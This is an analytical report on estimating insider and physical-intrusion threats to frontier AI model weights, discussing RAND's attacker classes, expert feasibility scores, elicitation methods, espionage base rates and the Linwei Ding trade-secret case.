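# Estimating the Threat from Insiders and Physical Intruders to Frontier AI Model Weights

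## What is being protected, from whom, and what a threat rating says

Threat estimation for AI model weights is the part of security planning that judges how likely someone is to steal a trained AI model, and by what route. Routes include remote hacking, insiders the developer already trusts, and physical entry to the building that houses its machines. Planners have to estimate the insider and physical threats from different evidence, much of which predates modern AI and comes from espionage cases and guarded sites.

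### What a thief gets

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training. Developers spend money on data and computing to produce them, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes the weights as the end product of the whole investment. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND that supplied much of the field's vocabulary, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model costs very little by comparison. RAND put it at under half a cent per thousand tokens at the time, where a token is a word or part of one.

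A thief therefore needs only a copy of the file, enough computing power to run the model, and its architecture, which is the structure that the numbers fill. The architecture is a much smaller secret that many more employees know, and RAND adds that a thief might infer it from the weights.

Most of the developer's safeguards would not prevent misuse of stolen weights. Usage monitoring and account bans run on the developer's own servers, so they don't apply to a copy running elsewhere. Other limits, such as a trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests, are often built into the weights, as *AI Security Priorities* notes, but whoever holds the weights can remove them by retraining the model.

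A developer cannot undo the theft of its model weights. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft, and if it does, it cannot disable the copy as it could cancel a stolen password. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. Most of the loss probably comes with the first copy, although a second thief could add to the harm if the first kept the file to itself. An estimate should therefore measure the chance of at least one successful theft while the model is still worth stealing, rather than the average number of thefts per year.

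Model weights are one object in a known place, and stealing them means moving a large file, which a defender can watch for. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights with the techniques and design know-how behind a model, which exist in code, documents and researchers' heads and can leak in a conversation.

### Why people and buildings need estimates of their own

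A hypothetical developer stores its weights as a single 2-terabyte file in one data centre, and fifty people can access them. These numbers are illustrative but not unrealistic. RAND wrote in 2024 that frontier models reached terabytes of storage. Some of the experts it consulted insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to roughly the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The single location is the most generous of the three assumptions, since weights sometimes still sit on researchers' own hardware and laptops, according to the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI.

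Patching software within hours and having excellent defences against hackers would not change the odds that one of this developer's fifty accepts a bribe or that a technician walks out with a drive. RAND lists 38 ways of attacking weights, in nine categories. Twelve of them fall under human intelligence (exploiting people) or unauthorised physical access. RAND warns that extra spending on defences against one category does not compensate for gaps in another, because separate categories can be independent paths to the weights.

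RAND expects the large size of frontier models to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. This is plausible when the file has to leave over a network, but less so when someone can carry it out on a pocket-sized 2-terabyte drive. RAND also concludes that encryption alone will not keep data from an attacker with physical access. An intruder who reaches a machine may be able to plant something that takes effect when a legitimate user next unlocks the data.

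### Kinds of insider

An insider is a staff member, contractor or vendor who has authorised access to an organisation's systems or premises and could misuse that access. Permission to use the weights does not cover every use, so an engineer who is allowed to open the file but passes it to an outsider has stolen it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) separates insiders from outside attackers in much the same way, and covers outsiders only when they collude with an insider.

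Insiders differ in why they act, and the reason affects how a planner can estimate them.

- **Careless.** A large portion of insider risk, according to RAND, comes from people who mean no harm. They keep a forgotten copy or set a permission wrongly. Such a person steals nothing, but makes somebody else's theft easier, so carelessness belongs in the estimate of how well the defences hold.
- **Disgruntled.** This insider starts alone, out of a grievance or sometimes a conviction. The rate depends on the workforce and on how the employer treats it.
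- **Bribed or persuaded.** Here the initiative comes from outside. The recruiter can pose as anyone and can fit the story to the employee's beliefs, so loyalty to the employer protects less than one might hope. RAND's examples include Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade and whom Cuba recruited through her opposition to US policy in Central America.
- **Coerced.** An attacker threatens the employee or the employee's family, or exploits an earlier misstep that the attacker arranged. A person with no debts and no resentments can still end up here.
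- **Planted.** A state trains a candidate before the candidate applies for the job. RAND considers this much more costly than opportunistic recruitment and also more reliable. Exposure grows with the number of people hired, since each hire is a chance to let one in.

For disgruntled staff, treating the fifty people as fifty independent small chances is a reasonable first approximation. It fails when an intelligence service is behind the attempt, because whether anyone offers a bribe, makes a threat or sends a job candidate then depends largely on whether the service decides to target this developer. If it does, it can approach several of the fifty in turn, so their individual chances rise together, which an average rate per employee does not show.

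RAND's human category also includes two routes that don't require any individual employee to betray anyone, so vetting the fifty people would not catch either one. An investor or partner can use its leverage over the company to get access, or executives can agree to grant it.

### Kinds of physical intrusion

Physical intrusion means entering a place or handling a device that holds or gives access to the weights, without authorisation. The simplest form is a break-in. RAND cites a data facility in Chicago where attackers incapacitated the guard and stole thousands of dollars' worth of server equipment, the fourth break-in there in two years. The most extreme form is seizure by armed forces, which only states and exceptionally large criminal organisations could attempt.

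Quieter intruders misuse the access that a visit or a maintenance job gives them. At the London offices of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank, people posing as overnight cleaners installed devices that recorded keystrokes, as part of an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. Sometimes the attacker stays outside and plants a device that someone else carries in. The malware that infected the US Department of Defense in 2008 arrived on a USB drive that someone had found in a car park on a base in the Middle East. Hardware can also leave the building without any intruder. A thief took a laptop holding records on 17.5 million US veterans and serving personnel, and companies have repeatedly thrown away drives without destroying the data on them.

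None of these cases involved model weights, so they show that the methods work but not how often anyone would use them against an AI developer. The closest RAND comes to a frequency is reporting that almost 12 per cent of more than 20,000 publicly reported US data breaches had some physical element. That percentage covers breaches of every kind, and RAND cautions that the definition of "physical" behind it may differ from its own. A planner cannot use it to estimate how many intrusions to expect at one data centre in one year.

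The insider and intruder categories overlap, and a careless planner will count the same case twice. A cleaner with a valid pass who tampers with a server is an insider, while a stranger in a cleaner's uniform is an intruder. If an employee holds the door open for the stranger, the case involves both an insider and an intruder.

### RAND's classes of attacker and levels of protection

RAND sorts attacks into five operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5, by the attacker's resources and skill. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop attacks in the class with the same number. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint both sets of definitions, and the table gives shortened versions.

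| Class of attack | Roughly comparable to | Matching protection |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: likely stops them |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000, no prior access | SL2: likely stops most |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million, no prior access; or an insider with far fewer resources and significant access | SL3: likely stops them |
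| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, state resources | SL4: likely stops most |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, state resources | SL5: "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most |

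The classes describe operations rather than organisations, so a half-hearted attempt by a strong hacking group counts as OC2. The wording is also less firm at the top of the scale, and RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

Insiders fit this scale awkwardly. RAND places them in OC3 with crime syndicates because it judges that robust defence against either takes similar investment, even though the specific measures only partly overlap. A resentful researcher acting alone belongs in that class. An engineer bribed or planted by a foreign service is better seen as part of an OC4 or OC5 operation, since those classes explicitly include people skilled in human intelligence and physical operations. A developer that meets SL3 can therefore claim protection against the lone researcher but should be cautious about claiming it against the engineer.

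SL2 excludes insiders by design, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. It does require a guarded data centre and a visitor log, so the invented developer at SL2 would have some protection against physical intruders but none against its own fifty people.

### What a rating has to state

Security planners usually separate threat, vulnerability and consequence. Threat concerns the attackers: who wants the weights, who is able to try, and how likely a try is. Vulnerability is the chance that a try succeeds against the defences in place. Consequence is the damage that follows, from lost business to misuse of the model. The first two combine into a probability, here for a single possible attempt:

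P(theft) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

Multiplying that by the consequence gives the expected loss. In practice, the three factors are not independent. A more capable model does more damage if stolen, so it attracts more attempts, and visibly strong defences may deter some attackers. RAND's feasibility scores, which rate how likely a single operation is to carry out a given attack, already account for the attacker's willingness to go ahead.

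A threat rating is a stated judgement, in words, a score or a probability, of how likely a given kind of attacker is to try or to succeed. A probability depends on whether it covers one person or a group, whether it counts attempts or successes, and over what period. To illustrate this with the invented developer, we assume that each of the fifty people has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of trying to take the file, that an attempt succeeds half the time, and that the fifty act independently. The chance of at least one attempt in a year is then 1 − 0.999^50, or about 4.9 per cent, and the chance of at least one success is about 2.5 per cent.

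| What the rating describes | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| One named person tries within a year | 0.1% |
| At least one of the fifty tries within a year | 4.9% |
| At least one of the fifty succeeds within a year | 2.5% |
| At least one of the fifty succeeds within five years | 11.8% |
| An attempt succeeds, once somebody makes it | 50% |

Any of these figures could appear in a briefing as "the insider threat", but they differ by a factor of 500. A usable rating has to specify the attacker, the target, the time period and whether the figure assumes that an attempt occurs. The target has to be precise because getting into the data centre, leaving with an encrypted drive and obtaining a file that runs are different events with different probabilities. The last two rows of the table are easy to confuse because people who design guards and barriers often assume an attack and ask only whether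 it would succeed.

Public statements seldom meet this standard. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were already inside OpenAI and Anthropic, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. The claim is unverified, and even if it is right, it covers only the probability that spies are present, not whether they can reach the weights or when they would act. A spy in the sales department is a much smaller threat to the weights than one among the fifty.

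Developers' own commitments can be just as vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that plans measures, following RAND's recommendations, to make theft "extremely difficult for non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors". The commitment names the attackers and the target but gives no date for "eventually" and no probability for "extremely difficult". The reviewers gave it zero on their test for quantitative security thresholds.

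## How experts scored insider and physical attacks

Too few thefts of model weights are known to calculate how often bribery or a break-in would work, so estimates rely on expert judgement. In the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defined the five classes of attacker, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) asked experts how likely each class was to succeed with each of 38 attacks. This produced 190 feasibility scores, 60 of them for attacks involving human intelligence or unauthorised physical access.

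### How RAND collected the scores

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, including eight in information security, and four were independent AI experts who had once worked at such companies. Six were government national security staff who specialised in information security, six came from the information security industry, and two specialised in insider threats. Twenty of the 32 worked in information security, and no group consisted of physical security specialists, so the panel had the least experience with insider and physical attacks.

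Experts first gave estimates on a five-point scale. RAND then showed them the tentative scores and asked what they would change, and finally held workshops where they could argue with one another in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. This was a sensible use of the experts' time, but it makes it hard to tell why an expert didn't comment on a score. One who left the extortion scores alone may have agreed with them or may have had no opinion. The published table does not show how many experts contributed to each score, so the two insider specialists could account for most of the bribery scores or hardly any of them.

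RAND used a rounded "center of mass" of expert opinion for the final scores rather than a strict average, because some experts answered in words or with ranges. It also disregarded answers that known cases contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attacker could not do something its members had already done several times. This check is reasonable, but it probably raises scores more often than it lowers them. For example, a few documented bribes can refute the view that bribery is infeasible, but failed bribes rarely become public, so there is seldom evidence to refute the view that it is easy.

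### What a score assumes

Each score stands for a probability range. A 1 means up to a 20 per cent chance of success, a 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, a 3 means 40 to 60 per cent, a 4 means 60 to 80 per cent, and a 5 means more than 80 per cent. RAND also gave its experts a description of the situation they were judging, and the scores are easy to misread without it.

The experts had to imagine a single operation against an average technology company with only widely available security, roughly SL1. If an attack was meant to defeat a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, they assumed the company had it. Our invented developer would be a harder target for intruders than that company if it had reached SL2. It would probably be about as exposed to bribery, because SL2 does not cover insiders.

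Each score assumes the attacker is the member of its class most capable of the attack in question. (A note under the table refers to an "arbitrary" member instead, but RAND gave its experts the longer explanation used here.) This assumption matters most at OC3, where criminal gangs and resentful employees share a score. Direct physical access gets a 3 at OC3, and a planner cannot tell from the table whether that describes burglars or somebody with a staff pass.

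An attack counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker get closer to the weights, even if several steps remain. If a theft needs three steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of working once the earlier ones have, each step would score a 4, but the whole theft would succeed only 34 per cent of the time. This gap is much smaller for some insiders. If the person who accepts the bribe is one of the fifty who can already open the file, little may remain to be done after the bribe.

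The score also combines three conditions: the target has the weakness, the attacker can exploit it, and the attacker is willing to do so if the theft requires it, given the costs and risks. Willingness is part of P(attempt) in the formula for the chance of theft. For example, an armed break-in gets only a 2 at OC4, which could mean that the attackers would usually fail or that most intelligence services wouldn't dare. A planner who multiplies RAND's score by a separate estimate of how likely a service is to dare counts the same reluctance twice. The score doesn't include whether the attacker chooses this developer as a target, so a planner still has to estimate that.

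### The scores for human and physical attacks

The table gives the scores from Nevo and colleagues for three ways of exploiting people and five kinds of physical attack.

| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a candidate in a job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Direct physical access to systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
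| Planting portable devices | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Evading physical access control | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Penetrating hardware protection | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Amateurs (OC1) and lone professionals (OC2) score 1 on every insider and physical attack except planting portable devices. They do better at remote attacks. For example, amateurs score 3 in the same table for attacking software that a company has failed to update. A developer worried only about these two groups can therefore reasonably spend most of its effort on stopping hackers.

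The score for bribery and extortion rises from 1 to 4 at OC3 and stays at 4 for OC4. I doubt that any expert thought a crime syndicate (OC3) was exactly as good at recruiting employees as a foreign intelligence service (OC4), since two attackers with 61 and 79 per cent chances of success would get the same score.

The scores for planting staff and evading access controls separate states from other attackers much more sharply. Both attacks score 1 for OC1 through OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. In the full table, nine attacks score 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for at least one of the two stronger ones, although RAND's text counts eight. Six of the nine are human or physical attacks, including seizure by armed forces, which scores 2 for OC5 and 1 for every other class.

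### How repeated attempts change the picture

The lowest band runs from zero to 20 per cent, so it covers both an attack that works one time in five and one that works once in a million tries, a 200,000-fold difference. When a theft can't be undone, much of the useful information is in such differences within the band.

The difference becomes obvious when attackers can try more than once. If each try has a chance p of success and the tries are independent, as with the fifty employees, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^10. All the attacks in the next table would score 1 for a single try.

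| Chance per try | Chance that at least one of ten succeeds | Band for the ten tries together |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 5 |
| 10% | 65% | 4 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 1 |

RAND acknowledges that many attempts raise the overall chance of success, but the scores don't include an estimate of how many to expect. Under its definition, the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. Those operations are spread across all their targets, so one AI developer might face several or none.

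Independence is also a strong assumption. A 10 per cent chance could mean that each try depends on separate chance events, such as whether a particular guard is paying attention. It could also mean that one company in ten has a weakness that an attacker can always exploit. In that case, ten tries against the same company have only a 10 per cent chance of producing a success, rather than the 65 per cent that independence implies. RAND's scores combine the two kinds of chance, because they include the probability that the weakness exists. A planner who knows the building can often separate them by checking for the weakness.

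### From scores to security levels

RAND used the scores to help decide which countermeasures belong at which security level. Countermeasures against an attack start at the lowest level whose matching class of attacker scores above 1 for that attack. Bribery first scores above 1 at OC3, so measures against it start at SL3. Planting portable devices scores 2 even for amateurs, so measures against it start at SL1. Measures against armed break-ins and penetrating hardware protection start at SL4.

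Besides applying the rule, RAND considered how measures interact and the need for several layers of defence, and it revised the levels in consultation with experts. For example, SL2 includes guarded data centres, although direct physical access scores only 1 at OC2.

The cut-off gives the security levels the same weakness as the lowest band. A developer who follows the rule strictly can leave out a measure against an attack that works almost one time in five. That may be acceptable for a rare attack on an ordinary company. It is harder to defend for model weights, where one successful attack could cause most of the loss, and harder still if the same class of attacker is likely to return.

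Under this rule, measures aimed specifically at employees planted by a state belong in SL4, because placing a candidate scores 1 at OC3 and 3 at OC4. A developer could therefore meet SL3, the level meant to stop insiders, without having any measures designed for planted employees.

The score of 40 to 60 per cent assumes that the planted employee works at an SL1 company. The chance should be lower at an SL3 developer, because limits on copying that hinder a resentful engineer should also hinder a planted one. But nobody has published a score for that case, so the planner has to estimate how much those limits help.

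### Where the experts disagreed

The experts gave broadly similar answers about ordinary hacking, but RAND reports "very varied responses" on physical access, human intelligence, supply chains, and unusual ways of reaching data or networks. Across all the attacks, the experts also agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. Both kinds of disagreement affect the scores for states that send spies or intruders, so those scores are probably among the least settled in the table.

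A single score hides disagreement among the experts. A 3 could come from a panel in which everyone thinks the chance is about 50 per cent, or from one in which half say 10 per cent and half say 90. Planning around a middling risk makes sense if the experts agree. A split suggests that some of them know something the others don't, or that they have different attacks in mind, and the planner ought to find out which before using the number. RAND's table gives no ranges, so readers can't tell whether the experts agreed.

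The experts also disagreed about defence. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every class of attacker, while others held that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If the first group is right, the extra cost of SL4 and SL5 is wasted. If the second is right, a developer facing an OC5 attacker should think mainly about delay, detection and whether to create the weights file at all.

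Experts agreed more about insiders in general. They broadly accepted that insiders are a significant source of risk and deserve significant effort. This helps set priorities, but people who consider a risk significant can still differ widely on its probability.

### Whether the scores are too low

RAND gives several reasons to suspect that its scores underestimate the threat. For spies and intruders, the most persuasive is secrecy. Many of the national security experts said the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Advanced attackers also often go undiscovered for years, so an estimate based on detected cases will be too low, particularly for the most capable states.

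Another reason is that analysts often judge an attack by what it would cost to develop from nothing, but a state can reuse what it already has. RAND's example is a software flaw worth $500,000, and the same reasoning applies to people. An intelligence service that already has trained agents looking for technical jobs can send one to an AI developer for much less than it would cost to train a new one.

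RAND also expects attackers to have methods its experts have never heard of, new methods to appear, and existing ones to become easier. Its analysis mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. A developer faces a considerably harder problem if its own government has a record of using state power for cyber or physical operations at home, since that government may not need to bribe or evade guards.

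The scores may also err in the other direction, because they assume a weakly defended company and the ablest attacker in each class, and they count partial progress as success. A planner who reads them as the chance of theft from a well-defended developer will usually overestimate that chance for a single operation by a single route. RAND's warnings are about whether the experts understood what attackers can do, which is a separate question. I don't think the two effects simply cancel, because a planner can correct for the first, but the second is mostly unknown.

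Another problem is the scores' age, since they describe what was feasible in 2024. RAND marked seven attacks as likely to change very rapidly, and none of them is a physical or human intelligence attack. That seems right for the methods, since bribery works much as it did decades ago. But the scores also include the attacker's willingness to act, and a state may spend more and take greater risks to steal a more capable model.

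### What changed in the 2026 report

In a later RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used the same method to assess how attackers might obtain a different asset, the techniques and know-how behind AI models. They kept the five attacker classes, the nine categories of attack and the idea of five matching security levels. They describe 38 of their 44 attacks as carried over and six as new.

The human category grew from five entries to seven and the physical category from seven to nine. The additions include seduction, leaks by former employees, drawing secrets out of someone in conversation, removing devices or storage, and looking over someone's shoulder. Most of these threaten weights much less than they threaten ideas, since nobody can memorise a 2-terabyte file. The exception is removing storage, which the invented developer should take at least as seriously as a laboratory protecting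 its ideas would.

The panel was smaller than the 2024 one but had relatively more experience of spying. Twenty experts took part, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. Three had expertise in human intelligence attacks. The experts filled in worksheets before the workshop, and RAND interviewed eight experts individually. The team also compared how capable attackers seemed with how strong the defences seemed, and used the gaps to adjust the security levels, a step the 2024 method did not include.

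The scoring itself is harder to interpret because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe it in two ways. In their account of the method, experts judged feasibility on a binary scale, and the team then combined these judgements and converted them to a five-point scale. Elsewhere they describe ratings from 1 to 5 and say they used the same methodology as in 2024. If 16 of 20 people answer yes to "is this feasible?", 80 per cent of them agree that the attack is feasible, but each might think it would work only 30 per cent of the time. A 4 produced this way would not mean a 60 to 80 per cent chance of success.

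A planner also cannot compare the two sets of scores line by line, because the 2026 report contains no score table. It refers readers to an appendix for the full results, but that appendix is about dividing information into compartments. The report instead describes the findings in words. Participants rated human intelligence and other non-cyber threats as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs, and named human intelligence as their highest priority.

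This is not a new score for stealing weights, although it looks like a sharp rise from the 1s that amateurs received for bribery and extortion in 2024. Much of the concern was about employees who accidentally give away ideas at conferences or social events, so it would be a mistake to raise the invented developer's bribery estimate because of this.

The 2026 panel disagreed about physical security. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced measures, such as shielded rooms, were necessary or worth the cost, while most from the intelligence community thought they were essential against states. An expert's background may therefore affect their estimates. The 2024 panel came mostly from information security and AI companies, and a panel with more former intelligence officers might have scored physical attacks higher. It might also have overestimated the threat from spies,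 and the scores alone don't show which background gives better estimates.

The two reports broadly agree about planted staff. At their fourth level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely on confining each employee to one compartment of knowledge, so that an operative who gets in learns only part of what the company knows. They concede that detecting the operative remains difficult, and they regard the government-style clearances at their fifth level as a more direct but still imperfect defence. Compartments help less with weights, because a planted employee among the fifty needs only the compartment that contains the file.

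### What structured elicitation would do differently

Research on expert elicitation, the formal collection of specialists' judgements, offers ways to improve on both reports. Researchers in ecology and biosecurity developed one of these, the IDEA protocol, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate". Each expert first studies the question and answers it privately, with a low, a high and a best estimate. The group then sees the anonymous answers and discusses why they differ. Everyone answers again in private, and the organisers combine the second answers using a formula fixed in advance.

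RAND's rounds and workshops broadly resemble this. The main differences are that, under IDEA, every expert answers before seeing a group result, and the ranges are kept. Experts who see a tentative score of 4 may choose a score closer to it than they would have chosen on their own. Private answers also make it easier for a junior insider-threat specialist to contradict a senior security chief.

The question would also need to be more specific. For the invented developer, experts might be asked, "A leading foreign intelligence service has decided to obtain this file and has one year. What is the chance that at least one of the fifty people hands over a working copy in return for money?" This wording specifies the attacker, the target, the period and what counts as success, and it assumes the decision to attack has already been made. An answer of 0.5 per cent would be recorded as given, but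 it would become a 1 on RAND's scale.

The risk analyst Roger Cooke proposed a further step, which is to test the experts. In his classical model, they also answer calibration questions whose true answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each one, an expert gives three values: a low one that the truth has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, a middle one with even odds, and a high one that the truth has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. These create four intervals, and over many questions a well-calibrated expert should find 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the true answers in them. Cooke measures the departure from that pattern as

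2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

where N is the number of questions, s is the share of true answers that landed in an interval, p is the share that should have, and the sum runs over the four intervals. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck, which comes from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose that two experts answer ten such questions. The true answers fall in Anna's four intervals 1, 4, 5 and 0 times, which gives her a calibration score of about 0.68. They fall in Ben's 2, 3, 3 and 2 times, which gives him about 0.10. Ben is overconfident, because his ranges contained only six of the ten true answers when they should have contained nine. Cooke's method then multiplies calibration by a measure of how informative the ranges are, so that experts can't gain weight by giving very wide ones.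 If Anna and Ben are equally informative, Anna gets about 87 per cent of the weight.

How the experts are weighted can change a security decision. Suppose Anna puts the chance of a successful bribe at 5 per cent and Ben puts it at 60 per cent. A plain average is 32.5 per cent, which scores 2 on RAND's scale and triggers a countermeasure. Cooke's weights give about 12 per cent, which scores 1 and triggers none. These numbers are illustrative, and with real experts the weighting could just as easily raise the estimate.

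Good calibration questions are hard to find. Ten is a small sample for judging an expert, and many of the true answers about state espionage are secret. Organisers could use results from authorised break-in tests at comparable buildings, or details of prosecuted spy cases that the experts are unlikely to remember. Predicting those well shows some skill with uncertainty, but it is less clear that the same expert can predict what a foreign intelligence service would do to fifty AI researchers. Researchers still argue about how much weighting experts by their test performance improves on weighting them equally. I would run the test anyway, mainly because it would expose overconfidence before anyone used the experts' estimates to set a security level.

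## Estimating how often insiders steal

RAND's scores cover how likely an operation is to work, but not how many of the developer's fifty people would ever try to take the file. To estimate that number, planners usually start with a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a comparable population. For insiders, the usual unit is the person-year, which is one person with access for one year.

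### How to build a base rate

A planner chooses a comparison population, counts the known cases over some period, and divides by the person-years in that period. Some cases never come to light, so the count also needs a correction:

rate = known cases ÷ (share discovered × person-years)

As an illustration, suppose a workforce of 20,000 had ten known thieves over ten years. That is ten thieves in 200,000 person-years, or one per 20,000 person-years. If only half of the thieves were discovered, the true rate is one per 10,000.

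The share of insider thieves who are discovered is the hardest part to estimate, because nobody can count the ones who haven't been found. Some are found only years later, so counts for recent years are nearly always too low. John Walker, a US Navy radioman, spied for about 20 years before his arrest in 1985, so a count made in 1980 would have missed him.

The estimate also depends on whether the rate counts people who start stealing in a given period or people who are stealing at a given moment. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 employees starts stealing each year and goes unnoticed for five years. A company of 5,000 would then have 2.5 active thieves on average, and a 92 per cent chance of having at least one. For a group of 50 employees, the chance is 2.5 per cent. Jacob Coxon's claim that spies are almost certainly inside the big AI companies could therefore be true even if the risk from the few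 people who can reach the weights is low.

### Spies in the US government

The best-documented population is Americans who spied on their own country. PERSEREC, a research centre of the US Department of Defense, has kept a database of them since 1987, based mostly on public sources. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes 209 people in the database, 67 of whom began spying in 1990 or later.

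The study doesn't include a matching count of person-years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence counted about 5.1 million people with security clearances in 2013 and 4.2 million in 2015, but earlier counts are less complete. If the average from 1990 to 2015 was 3.5 million, which is a rough assumption, the period contains 91 million person-years. That would mean about one new spy per 1.4 million person-years, so a group of fifty people would have about a 0.004 per cent chance each year of including a new spy.

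That is almost certainly too low for an AI developer. Many clearance holders rarely see anything a foreign state would pay for, while each of the fifty can reach the weights. Clearance holders have also passed a government background check, which may make them less likely to steal. The database covers only Americans, so it would exclude two of the AI-company engineers described below, who were foreign nationals with US residency. If investigators found only one spy in ten, the true rate would be ten times as high.

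Other features push the rate up. The 67 include some people who never held a clearance and so don't belong in the denominator. Only 78 per cent, or about 52 people, committed what Herbig calls classic espionage, which means passing controlled national security information to a foreign government. The others leaked information, broke export laws or committed related offences. The database has grown from 150 people in Herbig and Wiskoff (2002), *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, to 173 in Herbig (2008), *Changes in Espionage by Americans*, and then to 209. Part of the last increase reflects a wider definition of espionage, so not all of the rise can be read as a growing threat.

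Three-quarters of the recent group successfully passed information, and the authorities intercepted the rest before they could. This share probably understates how often spies succeed, because it excludes those who were never discovered. If another 67 went undiscovered and all of them succeeded, the share would rise from 75 to about 87 per cent.

### Trade secrets, insider case files and nuclear material

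Prosecutions for stealing trade secrets come closer to an AI company's situation, because the victims are usually private employers and the thief often wants a better job or a business of their own. In a study for the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organisation, legal scholar Andrew Kim counted 276 individual defendants charged under the US Economic Espionage Act between 1996 and 2020. Nobody knows how many Americans handle trade secrets, but if we assume ten million for illustration, about one defendant was charged per 900,000 person-years.

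Prosecution counts mostly understate theft. Companies often sue, negotiate or say nothing instead of involving prosecutors, who bring charges in only some of the cases they hear about. Some defendants shouldn't be in the count, though, because a charge isn't proof of theft. Enforcement priorities also affect who appears in the data. Kim's study was about racial disparities in these prosecutions, and a planner who used the defendants' backgrounds to rate employees would be partly measuring where investigators had looked.

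The CERT Division at Carnegie Mellon University has collected insider cases, including fraud, sabotage and theft of intellectual property. *The CERT Guide to Insider Threats* (2012) drew on more than 700 of them, and the collection has grown since. It can't be used to calculate a rate of theft because CERT didn't follow a fixed workforce, so there are no person-years to divide by. The collection is more useful for learning how thefts unfold. Many of the people who stole intellectual property did it within about a month of leaving their jobs, a pattern that recurs at AI companies.

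Nuclear facilities resemble the invented developer in a different way, since a small group of trusted people has access to something exceptionally dangerous. Researchers have documented about twenty seizures of stolen highly enriched uranium or plutonium since the early 1990s. Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), report that insiders or people with inside help committed the known thefts whose circumstances are clear. If we assume, again for illustration, that 100,000 people worldwide had access over 30 years, twenty thefts would mean one theft per 150,000 person-years.

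Even closely guarded nuclear material sometimes disappeared unnoticed. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an employee of a Russian nuclear institute in Podolsk, took about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in small amounts over several months. The plant's accounting tolerated small losses, and police caught him by chance. Copying model weights doesn't leave a measurable shortfall as stealing uranium does, so the share of thefts discovered could easily be lower.

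### Known cases at AI companies

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he took more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets over about a year. They covered Google's AI chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training models, and a custom network card. The list doesn't include model weights. Ding told potential investors that he could build such a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

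Google's investigators questioned Ding on 8 December 2023, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Former Google engineer stole confidential AI information for Chinese company, feds say* (2024), which cites the indictment. That was about 18 months after his first upload and seven months after his last. Ding said he had kept the files as examples of his work and had no plans to leave, but he resigned on 26 December. The Justice Department says he downloaded the stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning. If both dates are right, he did so after Google questioned him.

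A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release. The prison term exceeded the standard range, which NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* gives as zero to six months. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) also reports restitution of nearly $190,000.

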